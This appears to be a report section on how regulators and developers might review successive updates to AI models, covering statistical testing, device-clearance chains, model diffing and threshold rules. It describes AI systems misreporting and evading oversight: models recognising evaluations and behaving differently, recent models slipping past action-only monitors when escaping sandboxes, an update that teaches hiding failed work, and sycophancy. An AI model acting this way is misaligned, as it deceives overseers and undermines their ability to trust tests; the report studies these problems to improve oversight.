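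### Worn-out test sets and changing patients

Testing every update on new data is expensive, but reusing the same test set creates another way for errors to accumulate. The developer learns something about the test set from each result, and later versions may improve on those cases without improving in general. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) limit this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* by telling the developer only whether an update passed.

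Even pass-or-fail answers give the developer information it can use to choose the next update. Over ten updates, there are 1,023 tests the developer might face, depending on the earlier results. Dividing a 5% error allowance equally among them would leave about 0.005% for each, so very few good updates would pass. The researchers instead transfer a successful update's share of the allowance to later tests, and take into account that successive versions tend to make similar mistakes. In their experiments, this approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the error rate. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes the work as part of a collaboration with the agency that began in December 2020.

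If the patients change too, a reviewer who uses fresh data may not know whether the model has improved or the test has become easier. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), a team at the FDA, propose three measurements for this problem in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*:

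- Learning is the new model's score minus the old model's score, both on the new test set.
- Potential is the old model's score on the old test set minus its score on the new one, which shows how much harder the test has become.
- Retention is the new model's average score on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones.

Suppose a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 between two reviews. If the old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new test set, learning is zero and the update contributed nothing to the rise. Retention is the most useful of the three measures for detecting slow decline, but it depends on how the test sets are weighted. With Burgon and colleagues' setting, the original test set counts for only about 10% of the average after four updates. That makes sense if the original patients no longer resemble current ones, but otherwise it can hide a serious loss in performance.

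Sun and colleagues address how errors accumulate over a system's whole lifetime. They studied AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion, and wanted each version to produce false positives no more than about 5% of the time. They allowed a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a version that exceeds this limit, and divided that chance among all future updates in shares that shrink with the square of the update's number. The first update gets about 61% of the allowance for updates, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates follow.

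The method was tested on two agents, one that judged whether two drug products deliver the same dose to the body and one that decided whether to launch features in a shopping app. An AI model acted as the developer and proposed ten updates to each. Without the method, false positive rates reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the shopping agent. With it, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given them.

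This works because Sun and colleagues can simulate as many new cases as they need and know the right answer to each. The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases they simulate, and nobody can produce as many correct answers for everything people ask a general-purpose chatbot.

### Chains of medical device clearances

Medical devices offer a real example of a moving reference. The existing device named in a 510(k) submission, called the predicate, may itself have reached the market through a comparison with an earlier device, and so on. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 paper on US device review, describes how "predicate creep" can leave a new device quite unlike the first one in its chain. One chain has three links:

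1. In 1995, the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, which tests for illicit drugs.
2. In 2005, it cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders as substantially equivalent to the drug test.
3. In 2008, it cleared a test that identifies where a cancer originated, with the autoimmune software as its predicate.

All three use a program to compare a patient's sample with a database, but a mistake about a cancer's origin has very different consequences from a mistake in a drug test.

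Chains of clearances can be much longer. DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010, after about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one of them, the ASR XL, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA said in 2018 that nearly 20% of current 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old.

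The agency added that this didn't mean the products were unsafe. Nor is the cancer test's unusual chain of predicates evidence that the test was inaccurate. The system can be reasonably defended. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can also ask for laboratory or clinical data on the new device itself. A long chain may reflect decades of gradual improvement, and requiring every manufacturer to start from scratch would delay useful devices.

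Still, the FDA reviewed every step in these chains. Most small updates to an AI model would get much less scrutiny under expedited review, and a developer can release as many versions in a year as a medical device might go through in decades.

### An update that changes other systems

Change can also accumulate across several products. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

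- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious if System A has rated the patient as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those whom System A rated as high-risk.
- System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's output.

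System A's vendor retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's original assessment planned for this kind of update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. But the patients System A now rates "high-risk" differ from those on whom the other vendors validated Systems B and C.

This could harm patients. Suppose the old System A rated 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk, and the new one rates 200. System C now waits longer before raising an alarm for the 100 patients who lose the label, though their risk may be lower than the old system estimated. Suppose 20 of them deteriorate after surgery. With its stricter setting, System C would have caught 18 in time, but with the looser one it catches only 15. System D relies on System C, so it may recommend sending home some of the three additional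 patients it misses.

Nobody has changed Systems B, C or D, so their weight change is zero. System A's vendor could compare the update with the original version and find only improvements. To discover the problem, someone would have to run old patient records through all four systems together. The hospital is in the best position to do this, but it may lack the staff or the access. CERRE considers it an open question how to divide responsibility among the companies.

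### Splitting one change into several

A limit on each update gives developers a reason to split large changes. If each update may change the weights by up to 2% from the previous version, a developer that wants to change them by 6% can release three 2% updates and avoid a full review. Developers can also split changes to stay under a limit on compute or on how many answers may change.

Feng and colleagues describe commercial reasons why manufacturers might make unnecessary changes, such as extending a patent, advertising a "new" product or making it harder for competitors to compare theirs. They also recognized that if their scheme granted extra error allowance for approval alone, a manufacturer could accumulate it by switching back and forth between two versions that each passed when compared with the other. The scheme therefore grants extra allowance only for proven improvements.

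EU banking rules ban splitting a material change into smaller ones, but such a ban would be hard to enforce for AI models. Developers have good reasons to release updates in small steps, which are easier to test and undo, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether three updates were separate changes or one change split to avoid review. Regulators can avoid judging intent by measuring the total change from a fixed reference version, so that three 2% steps in the same direction count as 6%.

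### Comparing with the last fully reviewed version

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the last version that had a full review, as the FDA expects device manufacturers to do. If the limit on weight change is 2% and each update changes the weights by 1%, a full review is triggered at the third update when the changes are all in the same direction, and at the fifth when their directions are random.

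Comparing each update only with the last fully reviewed version misses the loss of later improvements, as in Feng and colleagues' second simulation. Suppose a model refused 90% of dangerous requests at its last full review, and updates then raised this to 98%. A new version that refuses only 90% would pass, although users would be much less safe than with the previous version. Comparing each update with the previous version as well would catch this drop.

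Change can also accumulate from one full review to the next, as it can across successive 510(k) clearances. A regulator could prevent this by setting some fixed minimum standards, or by keeping the results of the first review for comparison.

### A cumulative limit

A regulator could instead limit cumulative change, measured either as the net distance between the current version and the last fully reviewed one, or as the sum of the sizes of all updates since then. For 50 random updates of 1% each, the net distance is about 7% and the sum is 50%.

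The running total is stricter but cruder. With a 5% limit, it would send the sixth update to full review regardless of direction, whereas the net distance would allow 25 updates in random directions. The running total also counts changes that cancel out. When OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update and restored the previous version, a running total would have counted the change twice, even though users had the same model as before. The net distance therefore describes the current model better, while the running total better reflects how much unreviewed work has gone into it.

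Both methods can trigger a full review at a bad time. If a model has used 4.9% of a 5% allowance, a small security fix could take it over the limit, and the developer might delay the fix to avoid the review. The encryption programme's faster route for vulnerabilities suggests releasing the urgent fix first and doing the full review afterwards.

A cumulative limit on weight changes would still miss new prompts and tools, as well as harmful updates that change the weights only slightly. To catch these, the reviewer would have to add up changes in behaviour instead.

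### Full review at fixed intervals

Reviewing at a fixed interval, as under Anthropic's former six-month rule, catches changes that measurements missed, including changes to prompts and tools. Developers also can't easily avoid review by splitting up updates, because the deadline doesn't depend on their size.

The main weakness of periodic reviews is delay. A developer that updates its model every week would release about 26 updates between six-monthly reviews, or just over 100 between the two-yearly reviews that Feng and colleagues suggest. If a harmful update is equally likely to arrive at any time, it will be in use for an average of three months before it is reviewed under the first schedule and a year under the second, unless someone notices it sooner. The flattery in GPT-4o became a problem within days. More frequent reviews reduce the delay but take up more of reviewers' time, some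 of it spent on models that have barely changed.

A scheduled review must also compare the model with earlier versions, or it may miss a decline that still leaves the model above the minimum standard. None of the three remedies would necessarily reveal the problem in CERRE's hospital, because each applies to one product at a time. The hospital would need to test the whole pathway whenever any vendor released an update.

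## What could be tested instead of, or alongside, the weights?

Instead of comparing weights, a reviewer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count the test cases that only the new version fails, test statistically whether the outputs differ, or compare the models' internal activity. All three usually take more work than subtracting two weight files. The first two don't require access to the weights, and they can detect changes to prompts and filters.

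### Counting newly failed cases

A regression suite is a fixed set of inputs, each with a rule for judging the reply. Developers build it from product requirements, past complaints and faults they have fixed. After an update, they run the old and new versions on the suite and sort the cases into four groups: passed by both, newly fixed, newly failed and failed by both.

The practice is older than today's chatbots. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Zeno*, interviewed 18 people who worked with machine learning, and 10 of them built test sets of this kind. One interviewee's speech-training company had to switch from Google's transcription service to Amazon's because Google's stopped detecting filler words such as "um" after an update. Most customers would hardly notice that change, and some might welcome it, so the company needed its own test. Another interviewee, who worked on a chatbot,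 said the team's test set had grown so large that requiring fewer than five failures made it "super hard to make progress".

An overall score can hide newly failed cases, as it did for the compressed models described earlier. In an experiment described in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, adding irrelevant text to test questions changed the overall score by a median of 0.7 percentage points across 32 pairings of a model and a benchmark, but changed scores on individual questions by a median of 6.8 points. The paper also recommends averaging the score changes in the worst-affected tenth of cases. If 10 questions out of 100 each lose half a point and the other 90 gain enough to compensate, the overall score stays the same, but this average shows the half-point loss.

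Counting changed outputs misses errors that both versions make. If a model recommended a dangerous drug dose before the update and still does, the count won't include that case, so the reviewer also needs to look at the cases that both versions failed.

### How many prompts are enough?

A small test can easily miss a rare failure that has become more common. To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, a reviewer needs roughly this many prompts for each version:

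n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With a factor of 7.85, the test detects a real change of this size 80% of the time (its power) and raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed (its significance level).

| Rise in the failure rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | About 7,700 |
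| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. For a rise from 1% to 2%, about 800 prompts are enough if the update causes new failures without fixing any old ones. If the two versions fail on largely unrelated prompts, the reviewer still needs about 2,300.

A model that fails none of 3,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time. In a product that handles a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

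Testing many behaviours also requires more prompts. With 50 categories, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless update would raise two or three false alarms on average. A reviewer can avoid most of these by testing each category at the 0.1% level, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 5,000 prompts per version in each category, or half a million replies in total.

Grading usually costs more than generating the replies. Running 2,300 prompts on two versions produces 4,600 replies, which cost $23 at 500 tokens each and an assumed $10 per million tokens. A person who spends two minutes on each reply would need about 150 hours to grade them all. An AI grader is much faster, but someone has to check its accuracy, and even a 1% error rate would make it hard to measure a 1% failure rate.

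### Testing whether the outputs differ

An output-difference test doesn't require an answer key. The tester collects several replies to each prompt from both versions, then calculates how much more the replies differ between versions than within each version. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester shuffles the version labels and recalculates it, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real labels produce a larger gap than 95% of the shuffles, the tester concludes that the versions behave differently.

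Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind in 2024 to check online services that offered Meta's Llama models. With an average of ten replies per prompt, it detected various alterations to a model with a median power of 77.4%. They found that 11 of 31 services gave outputs that didn't match Meta's released weights. With 25 prompts, a test like this takes only 500 replies, so a hospital or school could afford to run one to check for unannounced updates.

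Some tests are much more sensitive. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues described one that uses the probabilities a service reports for a single token of output. It could detect one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. But almost every update would set it off, so it would be a poor trigger for full review. The tester would still need to measure how large the difference is, for example by estimating the KL divergence, and determine whether it does any harm.

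Usama and Qadir found that even an unmodified model's replies vary a little, so a tester should compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one.

### Comparing internal activity

Model diffing compares the internal activations of the two versions, which are the numbers each layer produces as a language model processes text. A researcher gives both versions the same text, records the activations at one layer, subtracts one set from the other and averages the result. To interpret this average difference, the researcher can add it to the old model's activations as that model generates text and see how the text changes.

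In 2025, Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning in models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and adding the difference to the models' activations made the models write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent that could examine these differences was much better at working out the subject of the training than agents that could only question the models.

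Model diffing could therefore reveal an unexpected change even if nobody thought of the right test question. However, when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, the traces largely disappeared. A developer's routine updates usually cover many subjects, so they may be much harder to interpret than these experimental models.

The basic comparison takes little computing power. With five tokens from each of 10,000 passages and 4,096 activations per token, the data for one version come to about 0.4 gigabytes. More detailed methods train a second network to break the activations down into recognisable features. This takes far more text and computing power, and someone still has to interpret the features. In 2025, OpenAI used such a method on GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in versions with emergent misalignment. The reviewer also needs access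 to both versions' activations, and direct subtraction works only if the two versions have matching layers.

### Approving a training procedure

All these methods test one finished version, but developers often repeat the same training procedure with new data. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, an October 2026 study, examines how often such a procedure produces a bad model. It defines a recipe as everything that determines the result of training, including the base model, data, settings and software, except chance factors such as the order of the training examples.

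The researchers ran 36 recipes 59 times each, for 2,124 runs in total. Each run trained a model to detect false answers, and a model failed if its accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, was below 70%. Across their runs, 27 of the recipes had an average accuracy of at least 70%, but 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten. One recipe averaged 88%. Most of its runs reached about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with accuracy little better than guessing.

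The study proposes that developers publish a "recipe card" recording how many runs they made and how many failed. They must choose the number of runs, the required score and the acceptable failure rate in advance, and count every run, including those they discard. The card then gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. If no run fails, the numbers needed are:

| Claim about the failure rate | Confidence | Runs needed |
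|---|---|---|
| No more than 10% | 90% | 22 |
| No more than 5% | 95% | 59 |
| No more than 1% | 99% | 459 |

For a medical device with a predetermined change control plan, a recipe card could estimate how often retraining will meet the plan's acceptance criteria. The manufacturer would still have to test the version it releases.

The approach takes 22 to 59 times as much computing as a single run in the two less strict cases. In the study, 59 runs took less than seven minutes for the smallest model and about 2.6 hours for one with 14 billion weights. Repeating a large developer's reinforcement learning 59 times would not be feasible. The results also don't carry over to new data. A recipe with no failures in 59 runs on one task failed in 20 of 29 runs on a related one. The study measured only whether models fell short of a required accuracy, so it provides no evidence about how often retraining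 weakens refusals or causes other unsafe behaviour.

### Which evidence does an update affect?

*When benchmark inferences do not compose*, published in July 2026, argues that an update should reopen only the parts of a safety case it affects. For each claim, the reviewer records the system tested, the kind of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. An update that changes one of these reopens the claims that depend on it.

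The paper gives a hypothetical example of a law firm that tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses. Lawyers check each memo, and the firm will accept a defect rate of up to 3% after this check. One memo still has a defect, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.35%, and the system passes. If the firm then updates the legal database, it can reuse the rules for selecting requests and the scoring method. But it needs new memos, because the old defect rate was measured before the update.

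This saves the most work when engineers can trace the effects of an update. If a developer replaces only the safety filter, earlier tests of the unfiltered model remain valid. The effects of fine-tuning are harder to contain, so developers should not readily assume that any old results still hold after a weight update. The paper proposes narrowing an approval or attaching conditions to it if the supplier won't explain what has changed.

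### Untested behaviour and recognised tests

Every behavioural test depends on someone choosing the right inputs. For example, a larger sample of the same tests wouldn't have revealed the sycophancy in the faulty GPT-4o update. Real conversations cover more situations than a suite written by hand, but they include few emergencies or cases of serious misuse.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good results from such a test harder to trust, though it doesn't mean that the model was sure it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour in all of those cases.

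Comparing two versions can make this problem worse. Suppose both misbehave 5% of the time when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new one 96%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 4% to 0.2%. The update appears to have made the model 20 times safer, although its behaviour outside tests is the same.

Monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss, but it is becoming less dependable. AISI found that when models were told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected.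 A developer therefore can't safely replace testing before release with a promise to monitor the model afterwards.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether one simple number could limit the development of more capable models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

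*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers wouldn't cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

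A test based on the loss has a similar appeal to a weight-change threshold. Developers already calculate the loss, and nobody has to predict which dangerous ability will appear next. Unlike weight distance, the loss measures how well a model performs a task.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, so later reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports from Kaplan's post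 that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

OpenAI's own chart supports this objection. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He still considers perplexity highly useful as one measure among several.

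A limit on perplexity might slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

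Comparing companies is also difficult, because each measures the loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, so a minimum of 0.80 would stop only the second model. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test text.

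The two companies agree that loss is informative but disagree about how much a rule should rely on it. Pachocki never proposed using it alone. Loss is also poorly suited to reviewing updates, because two versions built on the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, however differently the developer has fine-tuned them. A rule based on it would therefore miss most of the updates that need a decision.

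### Four rules applied to five updates

In an invented example, a developer prepares five separate updates to the same fully reviewed model, which failed 23 of 2,300 safety prompts. The choice of rule affects which of these updates get a full review.

| Update | Weight change | Compute, as a share of original training | Failures in 2,300 prompts | What it does in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune on sales conversations | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% | 69 | Weakens refusals |
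| Compression to 4 bits | 10% | Less than 0.01% | 25 | No noticeable harm |
| New safety filter | 0% | 0% | 58 | Lets more dangerous requests through |
| Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | 2.6% | 40% | 22 | Teaches the model to hide failed work |
| New system prompt | 0% | 0% | 24 | Shortens replies harmlessly |

The weight rule requires a full review if the weights have moved by more than 2%. The compute rule uses the EU's limit of one-third of the original training compute. The behavioural rule requires a full review unless a non-inferiority test rules out a rise of one percentage point or more in the failure rate. The combined rule applies the behavioural test to every update, however small the weight change, and also requires a full review if the weights have moved by more than 2%.

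| Update | Weight rule | Compute rule | Behavioural rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune (harmful) | Expedited | Expedited | Full | Full |
| Compression (harmless) | Full | Expedited | Expedited | Full |
| New filter (harmful) | Expedited | Expedited | Full | Full |
| Reinforcement learning (harmful) | Full | Full | Expedited | Full |
| New system prompt (harmless) | Expedited | Expedited | Expedited | Expedited |

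The weight and compute rules each catch one of the three harmful updates, and the weight rule also sends the harmless compression to full review. The behavioural rule catches two but misses the reinforcement learning update, because none of the 2,300 prompts tests whether the model hides failed work. The combined rule catches all three but also sends the compression to full review. The developer could avoid that unnecessary review by setting a separate weight limit for compression, once it had tested how much its compression method affects behaviour.

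The combined rule does this well partly because of the particular numbers invented for it. Reinforcement learning often moves the weights only a little. If it had moved them by 1.5% instead of 2.6%, the harmful update would have passed both parts of the rule. A full review would help only if it included a test for hidden failures, which the developer's ordinary test suite did not.
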